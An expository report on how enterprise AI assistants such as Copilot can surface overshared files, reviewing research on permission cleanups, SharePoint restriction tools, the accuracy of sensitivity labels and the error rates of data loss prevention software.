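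Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, designed an interface that shows reviewers more about each user's job and access history. In a test with 340 participants, the interface was more efficient than two commercial systems in five of seven tasks. Accuracy improved in only one task and fell in another.

Baumer and colleagues asked 102 students to review permissions in a fictitious marketing department, with every decision preset to "accept", preset to "reject" or left blank. The presets saved time, reduced frustration and changed how much the students revoked. However, the researchers concluded that improving the overall quality of the decisions would take more advanced methods. In both studies, reviewers' speed was easier to improve than their accuracy.

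### A cleanup with a measured result

The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement comes from an experiment at Microsoft Research India. *Baaz* (Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg) describes software that looks for people whose access differs from their peers'. It compares the set of people who can open a folder against existing groups, such as email lists.

Suppose 13 people can open a folder, and 12 of them are the members of the HR mailing list. The thirteenth works in facilities. If U is the set of people with access and T is the set of people who fit no group, Baaz raises an alert when

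|T| / |U| < 0.5.

Here the ratio is 1/13, or about 8%, so the software flags the facilities person's access as possibly unnecessary. It ranks alerts by 1 − |T| / |U|, so those with the smallest ratios come first. An administrator then decides whether each alert is correct.

In 2009 the researchers ran Baaz on a file server holding 105,682 directories, at an organisation of fewer than 150 people. It raised 11 security alerts, ten of which were valid. Seven people had improper access to 1,639 directories, about 1.6% of the total. The administrator considered the errors important enough to correct immediately. Most arose because employees had changed roles, and one because a folder's owner had misspelt a name and given access to an unrelated colleague.

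The researchers also checked 276 directories by hand with their owners over two days and found four security errors that Baaz had missed. Baaz had found ten of the 14 known errors. It did less well on two other collections, where only nine of 25 security alerts were valid and another five flagged intentional exceptions.

The Baaz study is one of the few accounts of a permissions cleanup that counts the errors, counts the corrections and checks what was left. But it is a small example, and it doesn't show how quickly excess access built up again. Baaz is also poorly suited to the most common kind of oversharing. If the payroll folder is open to all 150 employees and the company has an all-staff mailing list, the two sets match perfectly and Baaz doesn't flag the folder. Das and colleagues also assumed that large differences in access were intentional, but the payroll mistake is as large as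 possible, since it gives every employee access.

### Hiding files and correcting permissions

Microsoft now offers several tools for the fourth step of the old procedure. They differ most in whether an employee who has the address of an overshared file can still open it. The table assumes the salary spreadsheet is on a SharePoint site that every employee can open.

| Tool | What it does | Who can still open the spreadsheet directly |
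|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of approved sites | Everyone |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Removes chosen sites from company-wide search and Copilot | Everyone |
| Restricted Access Control | Limits a site to named groups | Members of those groups at most |
| Permission reports | List sites and files with broad access | Everyone, until somebody acts on the report |
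| Site access reviews | Ask site owners to check who has access | Whoever the owner leaves on the list |
| Site lifecycle rules | Make inactive sites read-only, archive them or ask owners to act | Everyone, if the site only becomes read-only |

Restricted SharePoint Search limits Copilot to a list of up to 100 approved sites, plus employees' own files, files shared directly with them and files from sites they often visit. It also limits ordinary search, even for employees who don't have Copilot. Microsoft says the setting takes effect within an hour.

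This approach suits old, forgotten material because any site that nobody has approved stays out of the results, apart from those exceptions. The administrator doesn't need to know that the payroll site exists to keep it out. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended the same default for permissions.

Microsoft is withdrawing the tool. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) announced that no organisation could newly enable it after 31 July 2026 and that it would stop working on 31 January 2027. Microsoft won't transfer customers' settings to the replacement, and it warns that hidden content may become discoverable again. A company that approved 100 of its 400 sites and never reviewed the others would find those 300 back in search and Copilot, with their original permission problems unsolved.

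The recommended replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, reverses the default by leaving sites visible unless somebody restricts them, so an administrator has to know or suspect which ones are risky. Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, adds that the change may bring licensing requirements, because ordinary SharePoint licences include the old tool but not the new one. According to Petri, customers with at least one Copilot licence already have the new tool.

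Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* lists several limits:

- The restriction does not apply to OneDrive, where an employee may also have overshared files.
- It does not affect searches within a site or Microsoft 365's recommendation feed, so a hidden document might still appear in the way that Delve's suggestions did.
- On a site with more than 500,000 items, it can take over a week to reach search and Copilot.

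Copilot could also use a file on a restricted site if the employee had recently viewed, edited or shared it, until Microsoft closed this gap with an update in late July (Microsoft, 2026). *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) predicted no dramatic effect, since these employees had already found the files.

Advice differs on how many sites to hide. Microsoft cautions that hiding too many leaves Copilot with less to work from and can make its answers inaccurate or incomplete. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) recommends hiding any site when in doubt and reopening it if a business need emerges. Hiding when in doubt is the better advice for the first months of a rollout, because employees will complain about a missing document but probably not about one they should never have seen. The article also notes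 that if the company lets site administrators manage the restriction, they can turn it off, so it suggests training them to ask first.

Restricted Access Control blocks access as well as discovery. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) describes it as a strict list of allowed people that overrides a site's existing permissions. In the notation of the first section, those permissions might open a file to D ∪ I ∪ G ∪ L, but nobody outside the approved groups can open it. The old permissions remain in place, so they would presumably take effect again if somebody lifted the restriction.

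Microsoft (2026) announced in July that its search would also enforce this control. If this was the restriction in place when Claude Enterprise summarised a forbidden file in Microsoft's tests, the update should prevent such summaries.

The permission reports help administrators find sites to restrict. Microsoft's newer reports list individual files across the organisation that are open to "Everyone" or "Everyone except external users", and another report shows every site that a particular user or group can open. A separate risk assessment runs weekly, but Minasyan says it covers only the 100 most active sites by default. A site that nobody has opened for ten years won't be among them, so the company would need a custom assessment to find the payroll spreadsheet that way.

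With these reports, site owners make the final decision through access reviews. The research on reviews gives no reason to expect owners to be much stricter than department heads. Microsoft could make stricter decisions more likely by asking a narrower question, such as "Should all 5,000 employees be able to open this site?" That is easier to answer than 5,000 questions about individual people.

Site lifecycle rules and retention policies avoid some of these difficulties because they depend on age and activity. A policy that deletes files nobody has modified for years would have removed the salary spreadsheet without anyone having to identify it as sensitive. It would also remove old contracts and designs that somebody still needs, and legal holds may prevent deletion.

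### Microsoft's plan and its own rollout

Microsoft's three-phase blueprint, now called pilot, deploy and operate, sets an order for using these tools. In Minasyan's 2025 version, the pilot covers up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. The organisation then corrects overshared sites while it extends Copilot to everyone, and afterwards relies on automated policies and regular monitoring. The 100-site limit matches that of Restricted SharePoint Search, so organisations that start a pilot now will need another way to limit the content.

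Microsoft's *Copilot Oversharing Guidance Community Call* (2025), an invitation to partners, says that the plan sometimes allows full deployment in two to four weeks. Gillies allowed several months for a law firm. Both estimates could be right, because a company can hide its riskiest sites in an afternoon, but correcting their permissions requires decisions from people who may be busy or have left the company. Microsoft also sells Copilot, and its plan lets companies do much of the correcting after employees have started using Copilot.

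The company has described its own deployment in Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI*. Full-time employees may create sites and teams without asking the IT department, but every six months someone must confirm several things about each one:

- the label is correct
- somebody still needs the site
- the list of people with access is accurate and necessary
- the sharing settings are suitable
- the site complies with the rules on how long to keep content

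If nobody confirms a site, Microsoft considers it abandoned and may delete it, although the company archives deleted content for an extended period. Sites under a legal hold are exempt. This policy addresses the problem of departed owners. In Bauer and colleagues' study, by contrast, permissions stayed as they were when recipients ignored the monthly access lists. Still, a Microsoft employee can prevent deletion by confirming everything without checking, and the approval rates in other access reviews suggest that many will.

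Microsoft also changed how its employees share files. They had been giving access to large security groups because adding people one by one was too cumbersome and they didn't know which group contained everyone they needed. Microsoft therefore allowed organisation-wide links, except for highly confidential material. It maintains that these links do not expose files through Copilot to colleagues who never received the links, but Microsoft 365 for IT Pros says they make the information available to Copilot automatically. Microsoft's explanation is more detailed and matches its technical documentation, but a company can easily test it with two user accounts.

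The experience with security groups shows how a restriction can backfire. Johnson, Bellovin and colleagues had warned in *Laissez-faire File Sharing* (2009) that employees who can't share files through the official system will find another way. They cited interviews with 17 employees of HP Labs and Merrill Lynch, all of whom used USB sticks, and noted that people at Microsoft who normally used shared folders switched to email attachments when permissions made sharing difficult. An attachment reaches fewer people than a folder open to everyone, but the organisation can no longer see who has read it or withdraw it.

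Johnson and colleagues were developing an easier way to share Windows folders, so they had a stake in this argument, and much of their evidence for it is anecdotal. Wrongly refusing access can still do harm. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter point out in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* that in health care the consequences can be very severe. Counting only the permissions a cleanup removes will miss this harm.

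Microsoft's guide says the company tracks how many of its sites and files are overshared, so it has the data to compare the number before and after a change. The chapters on six-monthly confirmation and sharing links do not say whether the number fell after either change. They show that a very large company can run such a system, but not how well it works.

### How many organisations check first?

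Most organisations seem to introduce assistants without a full review of permissions. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, published the survey in September 2026. It found that 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data, and 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing first. The rest had done a partial review or none.

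Poireault's article doesn't make clear whether the 43% refers to all 327 respondents or only to the roughly 249 whose organisations had deployed or piloted a tool. About 141 respondents had done a thorough review on the first reading, and about 107, or a third of the sample, on the second. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as thorough.

Their other answers suggest that some rated themselves generously. Although 83% were sure that they always knew who could open their sensitive data, only 4% could list everyone with access for an outside auditor within an hour, and 55% would need at least a day. Forty-one percent had SharePoint sites open to all staff, and 47% named sites and teams without an owner as a key concern. Syskit benefits from a finding that companies are unprepared, but less from respondents' claims to be in control, and the contradiction between their answers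 doesn't depend on Syskit's interpretation.

In the survey, 90% of respondents had experienced or suspected a security incident caused by misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years, and 39% had confirmed one. Poireault does not report whether incidents were less common at organisations that had reviewed their permissions first, so the reported figures don't show whether reviews help. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because organisations that look carefully will also discover more incidents.

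### Can a list of test questions cover an assistant?

A tester who runs a keyword search for "termination letter" and goes through every match has seen every document in the index that contains that phrase. The same is true for each term on the tester's list, though the list may lack important terms.

A question to an assistant is a much weaker test, because the assistant searches by meaning and passes only the best-matching passages to the model. If a tester asks what people at the company earn and the assistant answers from the published pay policy, the salary spreadsheet may have ranked just below the passages the model received. An employee who asks what someone in grade 7 was paid in 2014 could retrieve it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros shows Copilot finding nothing interesting about salaries in response to one such prompt, but that result applies only to that prompt and that account.

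Some simple statistics show how little a clean test proves. Suppose a company tries n questions and none reveals anything sensitive. If the questions were a random sample of what employees ask, the highest leak rate p still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 200 test questions, p, the largest share of questions that could still produce an answer the company would not want, is about 1.5%. If employees ask 10,000 questions a week, that could mean as many as 150 such answers. The test questions also aren't a random sample, because testers tend to ask about dangers they already know.

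Searching by meaning helps the tester in one respect, because a single question about pay can replace several entries on Gillies's list. Test questions are a good way to find exposed files and to check that a correction has taken effect, but they cannot show that no exposed files are left.

The last step of the old procedure, reading real queries, can also be used with assistants. Microsoft's security tools show administrators how employees use Copilot, and a question about redundancies may reveal a subject that nobody had thought to test, but only after the employee has received the answer. White's objection to search logs is also stronger for assistants, because people reveal more in a full question than in a two-word search.

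An inventory of permissions avoids this weakness. The number of possible questions is practically unlimited, but software can read every access control list an organisation has. If "everyone" is on the payroll folder's list, a complete report will include the folder, whatever words the spreadsheet contains and however an employee might ask about it. Once somebody removes that entry and the index catches up, employees with no other permission to open the spreadsheet can't retrieve it with any question.

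## How accurate are sensitivity labels, whether people or machines apply them?

A permissions report can list every folder that all staff may open, but it can't show that the payroll folder is sensitive and the canteen menus are not. A sensitivity label is meant to record that difference. Labels also help when permissions are too broad. An administrator can block Copilot from using any file labelled "Highly Confidential", even if the person asking has permission to open it, but this protects only files that are labelled correctly.

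### How a file gets its label

A file's author can choose its label from a list. Universiteit Leiden's *Sensitivity labels*, a guide for the Dutch university's staff, gives four: Secret, Confidential, Internal and Public. Authors often know things that the text does not reveal, for example that a project is still unannounced. But they also forget to label files, and they interpret the categories differently. One manager may label the minutes of a budget meeting Internal and another Confidential.

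An administrator can instead set a default label for a whole document library, which Microsoft has allowed in SharePoint since 2022. Users don't have to remember to label their files, but every file gets the same label whatever it contains. If the default is Internal, a salary list saved in that library is labeled Internal.

The default also leaves files unlabelled if they were in the library before the administrator set it and nobody has modified them since (Redmond, 2026, *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*). A new policy labels these older files if they are Office documents or PDFs, but each organisation can have only one such policy, covering at most ten sites. A company with 400 sites would have to guess which ten hold old sensitive files.

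The third way is automatic. In its guide, Leiden tells staff that Microsoft 365 recognises patterns of numbers and letters and picks a label as soon as they open a document or start an email. Leiden warns that this can miss a new contract, the minutes of a confidential meeting or a report with sensitive company information, and asks staff to check every label. Pattern matching can also mark harmless files as sensitive. If the scan starts only when somebody opens a document, it won't reach old files that nobody opens.

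Labels can also pass from one file to another. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026, files created by Copilot have inherited the highest label among their sources. When Kusenberg, an IT consultant, asked Copilot for a Word report on a fictional acquisition, the report was labelled Highly Confidential, although Kusenberg had never chosen a label. This rule spreads mistakes as well as correct labels. A report that Copilot compiles from an unlabelled salary spreadsheet inherits no label from it, and one Highly Confidential source can put that label on a harmless summary.

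### Coverage and accuracy

A company can know what share of its files carry a label (the coverage) without knowing what share of those labels are right (the accuracy). Suppose it has 1,000 sensitive files. If 40% of them carry a label, that makes 400 files, and if 90% of those labels are right, 360 files have the label they need. A control that relies on labels then protects

0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36,

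or 36% of the sensitive files. Training that made every existing label correct would raise this only to 40%. Doubling the coverage at the same accuracy would raise it to 72%.

A default label can raise coverage without protecting any more files. Suppose the company gives the other 600 files the default label Internal, and its rule for Copilot blocks only Confidential and above. All 1,000 files now carry a label, so an administrator could report that coverage had risen from 40% to 100%. But only 360 labels are correct, the same number as before, so accuracy has fallen from 90% to 36%, and Copilot can still use the same 640 sensitive files.

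These percentages refer to sensitive files, and a company can't count those until it has found them. The share of all files that have labels is easier to measure but may be quite different. Staff might carefully label the documents they know to be sensitive and ignore everything else, or a default might label thousands of routine files. Wrongly labeling harmless files as sensitive is also a problem, because a rule that blocks them keeps useful material from the assistant.

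### How well do people judge sensitivity?

In *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis tested how well people judge the sensitivity of documents they did not write. Eight participants recruited from a university, all of whom had studied mainly politics or international law, each read 60 real government documents. They looked for personal information and information about international relations, both of which British freedom of information law exempts from release. Expert reviewers from government departments had already judged the same documents, and the researchers treated their judgements as correct.

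The participants had an hour of training with the experts' manual, including eight practice documents. They then worked through three batches of 20 documents, each with five sensitive ones. They had no help with one batch. For another, they saw predictions from a simulated classifier that made planned mistakes, and for the third, the predictions were always correct. The researchers varied the order of the batches so that practice and tiredness would not skew the comparison.

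They scored the participants by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sensitive documents judged correctly and the share of harmless ones judged correctly. The imperfect classifier got three of the five sensitive documents and 12 of the 15 harmless ones right, so its balanced accuracy was

½ × (3/5 + 12/15) = 0.7.

This is close to the 0.71 and 0.73 that the group's real classifiers had scored on government documents. Someone who called every document harmless would label 15 of the 20 correctly but score only 0.5, the same as guessing.

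| Help given | Participants' balanced accuracy | Reading speed, words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 151 |
| Predictions from the 0.7 classifier | 0.69 | 260 |
| Perfect predictions | 0.80 | 244 |

Without help, the participants did no better than chance. The imperfect classifier improved their accuracy and made them 72% faster. With perfect predictions, they could have scored 1.0 by accepting every one, but none of the eight did, and they scored only 0.8. People who check a machine's labels can introduce errors as well as remove them.

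According to *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), a longer report on the same experiment, participants did not agree with the classifier significantly more often when it showed greater confidence. Without predictions, they worked 40.5% more slowly on documents they judged sensitive than on the others, probably in part because they had to highlight the sensitive passages. With predictions, the gap shrank to 30.8%.

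Employees who label their own files might do better or worse than the participants did. An author knows why a document exists and who would be upset to see it circulate, while the participants had to work this out from the text. But the participants were trained and paid to concentrate on the question, while an employee usually picks a label while doing something else. The participants were also deciding what the public could see, rather than what colleagues could. The experiment more closely matches the job of labelling old files whose authors have left, such as the payroll manager's spreadsheet. The results are discouraging for that job, although eight people are too few to give a precise score.

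A company can measure how accurate its own labels are. Microsoft's *Manually classify sensitive assets* suggests training a pilot group and waiting a few weeks. The security team then collects the files that the group labelled by hand, adds known files that should have had a label, and compares each label with the one it would have chosen. The team can estimate accuracy from the labelled files and coverage from the known files. Microsoft's guide reports no results from this method.

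The method probably makes labelling look more accurate than it is. The pilot group has just been trained, and the files a security team knows about don't include the forgotten ones. Microsoft also advises leaving out encryption and other restrictions at first, to see how people behave without them. Once the restrictions apply, an employee who needs to send a file to a supplier has a reason to choose a lower label.

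A random sample from the whole organisation would be a fairer test, and it need not be large. If a team checked 100 randomly chosen sensitive files and found that 36 had the right label, the true share among all sensitive files would probably be between about 27% and 46%.

### How well do machines judge it?

Classifiers score very well when the documents already contain the answer. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) showed this with US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. Officials had classified each cable, from Unclassified to Secret, when they wrote it. The researchers grouped these classifications into sensitive and not sensitive, then trained software to predict each cable's group from its text.

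The text of the cables still contained traces of their official classification. Some paragraphs began with codes such as (C) or (S), some cables included a sentence stating their classification, and others repeated a notice about distribution. A simple classifier that counts words and gives rare ones more weight labeled 99.0% of cables correctly with these markings in place and 86.26% after the researchers removed them. The first figure comes from the raw collection and the second from a cleaned selection of 16,000 cables, so differences between the two sets might account for some of the drop.

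Something similar could easily happen in a company. Many contracts and board papers have "Confidential" printed at the top, which software will find without difficulty. A salary spreadsheet has only columns of names, grades and amounts. A vendor's demonstration of automatic labelling on marked documents won't predict how well the software labels the spreadsheet.

BERT, a fairly small language model, performed best in the benchmark, with an accuracy of 89.14%. It identified 86.66% of the sensitive cables and missed about 1,100 of 8,387. The ranking of the models is less reliable than their general level of performance, because the paper's text puts BERT 2.25 points ahead of the runner-up, while its results table puts it 0.57 points ahead.

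BERT read only the first 256 word fragments of each cable. This was a handicap because sensitive cables were usually longer, with a median of 276 words against 64 for harmless ones. In a follow-up, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combined two models and had the system read the end of each cable as well. The full version caught 93.54% of the sensitive cables, which cut the number missed to about 540. Judging by the published figures, the core version caught about 450 more sensitive cables than BERT but also wrongly flagged about 200 more harmless ones.

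The cables are real documents with official labels, so this benchmark is closer to company files than the other two machine tests are. But the cables are all one type of document, written by people who worked under formal rules for marking secrets. About half of them are sensitive. In a company with few sensitive files, the same software would wrongly label many more files as sensitive for each one it labeled correctly. The benchmark also treats the official labels as correct, so if an official classified a cable too highly, software that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

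A person and a model may not agree on what the categories mean. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a language model wrote 600 requests that employees of a fictional company might give to an AI agent, and rated the sensitivity of each as low, medium or high. One reviewer also rated 60 of the requests and agreed with the model on 36 of them (60%). They agreed far more closely about which tools each request required, with a score of 0.92 on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

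Most of the disagreements involved requests that the model rated medium, which the reviewer split almost evenly between low, medium and high. The reviewer then rechecked all 24 disagreements and decided that the human rating was right in 17 and the model's in six, with one left undecided. If the 36 shared ratings were also right, the model was correct on 42 of 60 requests (70%) and the reviewer on 53 (88%). The reviewer's figure is probably too high, since they were checking their own work.

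Noyan concluded that the ratings were too subjective and left them out of the evaluation. The sample was also small, with one person rating 60 invented requests rather than files. Still, many companies' labels also have middle categories, such as Internal and Confidential at Leiden. If a company blocks its assistant from files labeled Confidential or above, the assistant's access to a disputed file depends on which of those two labels the file gets.

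In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) used labels to decide who could read each document. They created 105 fictional clinic documents and labelled them by hand. Each label recorded how sensitive the document was and which roles, such as doctor or billing specialist, could read it. A simple program then used the labels to decide whether each of 24 fictional people could read each document, making 2,520 decisions in total. With the handwritten labels, every decision matched the researchers' policy.

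They then replaced the human labeller with a language model, testing six models, one of them in two settings. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of the documents, but the right list of roles for only 23% to 80%. Depending on the model, the program now allowed 9 to 64 disclosures that the policy forbade and refused 26 to 100 that the policy permitted. Every forbidden disclosure was due to a wrong list of roles, not a wrong sensitivity level.

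The best model's 86% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The models could see each document's type, and for 19 of the 21 types, all documents of the same type had the same sensitivity level. Anyone who knew which level went with each type could have labelled 90 of the 105 documents (86%) correctly without reading them. The best model did no better, although it had to work out those pairings itself.

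The models were also inconsistent. Each labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, and between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed between runs. Taking the majority of the five labels did not reliably help. Only one person wrote the handwritten labels, but this result holds even if some of them were wrong.

In a separate test, the models judged 214 disclosures from court cases about American health privacy law. The most accurate model matched the court's ruling in 87.8% of them, but it would have permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Most of its correct answers were about disclosures that the law allowed or did not cover.

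The clinic's documents were synthetic and had clear types, in a field with strict privacy rules. A company's shared drive is much less orderly, so models could well do worse there. Newer models may judge sensitivity better, but Thornton and colleagues argue that even a more capable model cannot recover a list of readers that the document does not contain. The salary spreadsheet doesn't show which three department heads were supposed to see it. A model might correctly label the spreadsheet Confidential, but someone would still have to correct the folder's permissions.

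### What assistants do with labelled and unlabelled files

A label alone does not stop an assistant from processing a file. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026), a tutorial for administrators, describes rollouts in which files are labelled Highly Confidential but no rule for Copilot refers to that label. An organisation can use Purview, Microsoft's set of data protection tools, to create a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that blocks Copilot from processing files with the label. Alternatively, the label can encrypt the file and withhold the right to extract its text, which Copilot needs to summarise it.

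The DLP rule leaves permissions as they are, so the employee can still open and read the file. It also requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences or an add-on. Bertram warns that a blocked file may still appear in citations and that the rule does not cover files an employee drags into a prompt. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), the rule was to expand in April 2026 to cover labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, including on an employee's own computer.

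Another setting stops Copilot from analysing files with a given label inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but Copilot can still use those files in Teams and Copilot Chat. The setting also interferes with automatic labelling in the Office programs, so a company that uses it to enforce one label may lose help in applying others.

Microsoft's May 2026 comparison of Copilot with three rivals, *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, also tested labelled, unlabelled and encrypted files. In the first four tests below, the testers gave each assistant a link to a file and asked it to summarise the file. In the last, they opened the file in Excel and used the assistant's add-in.

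| File | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive and labelled, with a DLP rule for Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Sensitive, no label | Read it | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Label encrypts the file; user has access | Read it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it |
| Same, with a DLP rule for Copilot | Blocked | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Decrypted a "content preview" |
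| Label forbids extracting text; file open in Excel | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |

The second row covers the salary spreadsheet, which all four assistants could read. Copilot has one more safeguard, a rule that checks the employee's question instead of the file. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025) explains that the rule looks for sensitive information types, which are patterns such as credit card numbers. A question about what people in grade 7 earn contains no such pattern, so the rule would let it through.

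The company had written the rule for Copilot, so it is hardly surprising that the products of Microsoft's competitors did not follow it in the first row. This is still a problem for a company that uses several assistants, because its 36% protection would apply only to Copilot, and only while the rule works. The rule failed for some emails in early 2026.

Encryption protected files from the rival assistants more reliably, because the assistants could not decrypt them. It also blocked the assistants from files that the employee was entitled to use. In Microsoft's test, withholding the extraction right stopped Copilot from summarising a file, but the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins for Excel summarised such a file once it was open. Bertram, however, writes that withholding the right blocks summaries everywhere.

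Claude could not decrypt a file in one test but produced a preview in another, although the only stated difference between the tests was a rule meant for Copilot. Microsoft does not explain why the results differed or say how often it repeated each test.

### The planned control for unlabelled files

Microsoft plans to close part of the gap in the second row for Cowork, its agent for multi-step tasks. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 3 December 2026) reports that a new DLP control would keep unlabeled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Microsoft's software has already classified them as sensitive. The article gives an estimated date of January 2027 for both the preview and the general release.

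This would go beyond the DLP rules that Microsoft (2026) announced for Cowork on 8 September, with a preview planned for that month and general release for October. Those rules block labelled sources and prompts that contain sensitive information, and stop such prompts from going to Bing. The announcement does not mention unlabelled files.

Protection based on content makes a company less dependent on labelling everything, as Albert Hoitingh points out in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), on the blog Information security and compliance. In the earlier example, labels protected 360 of 1,000 sensitive files, 600 had no label, and 40 had the wrong one. If Microsoft's software recognised half of the unlabelled files, content-based protection would cover another 300 and raise the protected share from 36% to 66%. The 40 mislabelled files would stay exposed if it applied only to unlabelled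 ones.

The gain depends on how many unlabelled files the software classifies before Cowork looks for an answer. Hoitingh adds that Microsoft is changing its built-in detectors, and advises companies to test for unexpected blocks and gaps. A detector that looks for card or passport numbers would miss the payroll manager's spreadsheet of names, grades and salaries, so Cowork could still use it.

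## How well has data loss prevention detected sensitive content, and what do its error rates predict?

Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans the content of files, so it can find sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Vendors designed much of it to stop secrets from leaving the company, for example in an email to the wrong address. Sensitive files that it misses stay exposed, and when it flags a harmless file, someone has to check the alert or an employee can't send the file.

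### How the software recognises sensitive content

The simplest detectors look for patterns. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, and the last is calculated from the other 15, so a detector can rule out nine in ten random 16-digit numbers. Passport numbers and passwords often have a recognisable format too. But a pattern can't distinguish a real password from an example in a training manual, and a redundancy plan has no fixed format to match. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested 48 patterns on 1,000 documents, nearly all produced by a text generator. The patterns identified 84% of the documents containing passwords and similar credentials, but none of the confidential or medical ones. They also flagged 12.8% of the harmless documents.

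Keyword detectors look for listed words, as Gillies did before the law firm's search rollout. Park (2010), in *A Text Mining Approach to Confidential Document Detection for Data Loss Prevention*, tested this at IBM on 957 files that each contained at least one phrase such as "IBM Confidential" or "do not distribute". Only 59% of them were confidential. Others used the phrase in passing, for example to explain when employees should mark a document "IBM Confidential". A rule that looked for these phrases in the first 15 sentences caught every confidential file, but only 57% of the files it flagged were confidential, slightly less than the 59% it would have achieved by flagging every file.

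Exact data matching is more precise. The company gives the software a table of real records, such as its payroll, and the software stores a hash of each entry, a short code that is always the same for the same text. It then checks whether text in other files produces the same codes. If it raises an alarm only when a name and a salary from the same row appear together, its alarms will rarely be wrong. Steve Roop of Symantec, which sold DLP software, recommended the method for customer, patient and employee records in Prince (2008), *DLP Technology Has Some Maturing to Do*. The method works only for data the company has registered. If the company registered this year's payroll, the software could miss the payroll manager's spreadsheet, because the salaries in it date from 2014.

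Document fingerprinting applies the same idea to text. Suppose the software stores a hash for every run of five words in a confidential memo that contains this sentence:

*The company will close its Leeds office in March and dismiss 40 staff.*

The sentence has 13 words, so it contains nine runs of five consecutive words. If someone copies it but changes "March" to "April", four runs still match. If an assistant tells an employee that Leeds is due to shut in March with 40 redundancies, no runs match, although the employee has learned everything that mattered. Vendors divide text in different ways, but Park called fingerprints in general "very brittle to small changes".

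A fingerprint that reliably catches a forwarded memo may not catch a summary of it. This is a serious weakness with assistants, because they mostly reword text. Data loss prevention software would have to check the memo itself before the assistant reads it.

Classifiers trained on examples of sensitive and harmless documents can recognise a new sensitive memo that matches no pattern or fingerprint. Park's classifier used the context of each confidentiality phrase, such as whether it was in capitals, whether "not" appeared nearby and how old the file was. It caught 86% of the confidential files, and 90.6% of the files it flagged were confidential. It therefore wrongly flagged about 50 of the 392 harmless files, or 13%. The test was unusually hard because even the harmless files contained a confidentiality phrase.

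### A classifier with very few errors

Hart, Manadhata and Johnson, in *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* (2011), reported much lower error rates. They presented the work under the name of Symantec's research laboratory, so the company had an interest in a good result. They wanted software that could check outgoing messages for secrets, and they tested it on five collections of supposedly private text:

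- 23 leaked documents from DynCorp, a military contractor
- 102 documents from senior figures in the Transcendental Meditation movement
- a private Mormon handbook, cut into pieces of 1,000 words
- 399 business emails from Enron, the failed energy company
- posts from Google's product blogs, which stood in for private documents

For comparison, each collection also had public documents, mostly from the organisation's website. The researchers added Wikipedia articles, Reuters news items and other texts unrelated to any of the organisations.

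The baseline was a standard classifier that learned which words are typical of an organisation's private documents and which of its public ones. It treated ordinary words such as "policy", "procedure" and "Afghanistan" as signs of confidential content, so it could mistake a news story about Afghanistan for a confidential DynCorp report. On average, 16.65% of the baseline's alarms were false.

Hart and colleagues improved on it in two stages:

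1. They added 10,000 Wikipedia articles to the training examples as harmless text. This made the classifier miss more secrets, so they shifted its dividing line between secret and harmless to compensate.
2. They trained a second classifier to sort documents into secret, public and unrelated. One of its main clues was the share of a document's rarer words that appeared in none of the known secrets.

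In the DynCorp collection, this share averaged 54% for secret documents and 96% for unrelated ones, so it separated the two groups well. In the Enron emails, the two figures were closer, at 83% and 99%.

The final version missed 1.6% of the secret documents (the false negative rate). It wrongly flagged 0.46% of the organisations' public documents (the false positive rate) and almost none of the unrelated texts. Only 0.47% of its alarms were false (the false discovery rate), compared with 16.65% for the baseline.

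### Why most alarms can still be false

The 0.47% would not hold in an ordinary company, because the false discovery rate depends on how many of the documents are sensitive. If p is the share of sensitive documents, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate, then the false discovery rate is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p].

With Hart and colleagues' average error rates, this is 0.47% only if about half of the documents are sensitive. The table applies the same error rates to a million files and varies the share that are sensitive.

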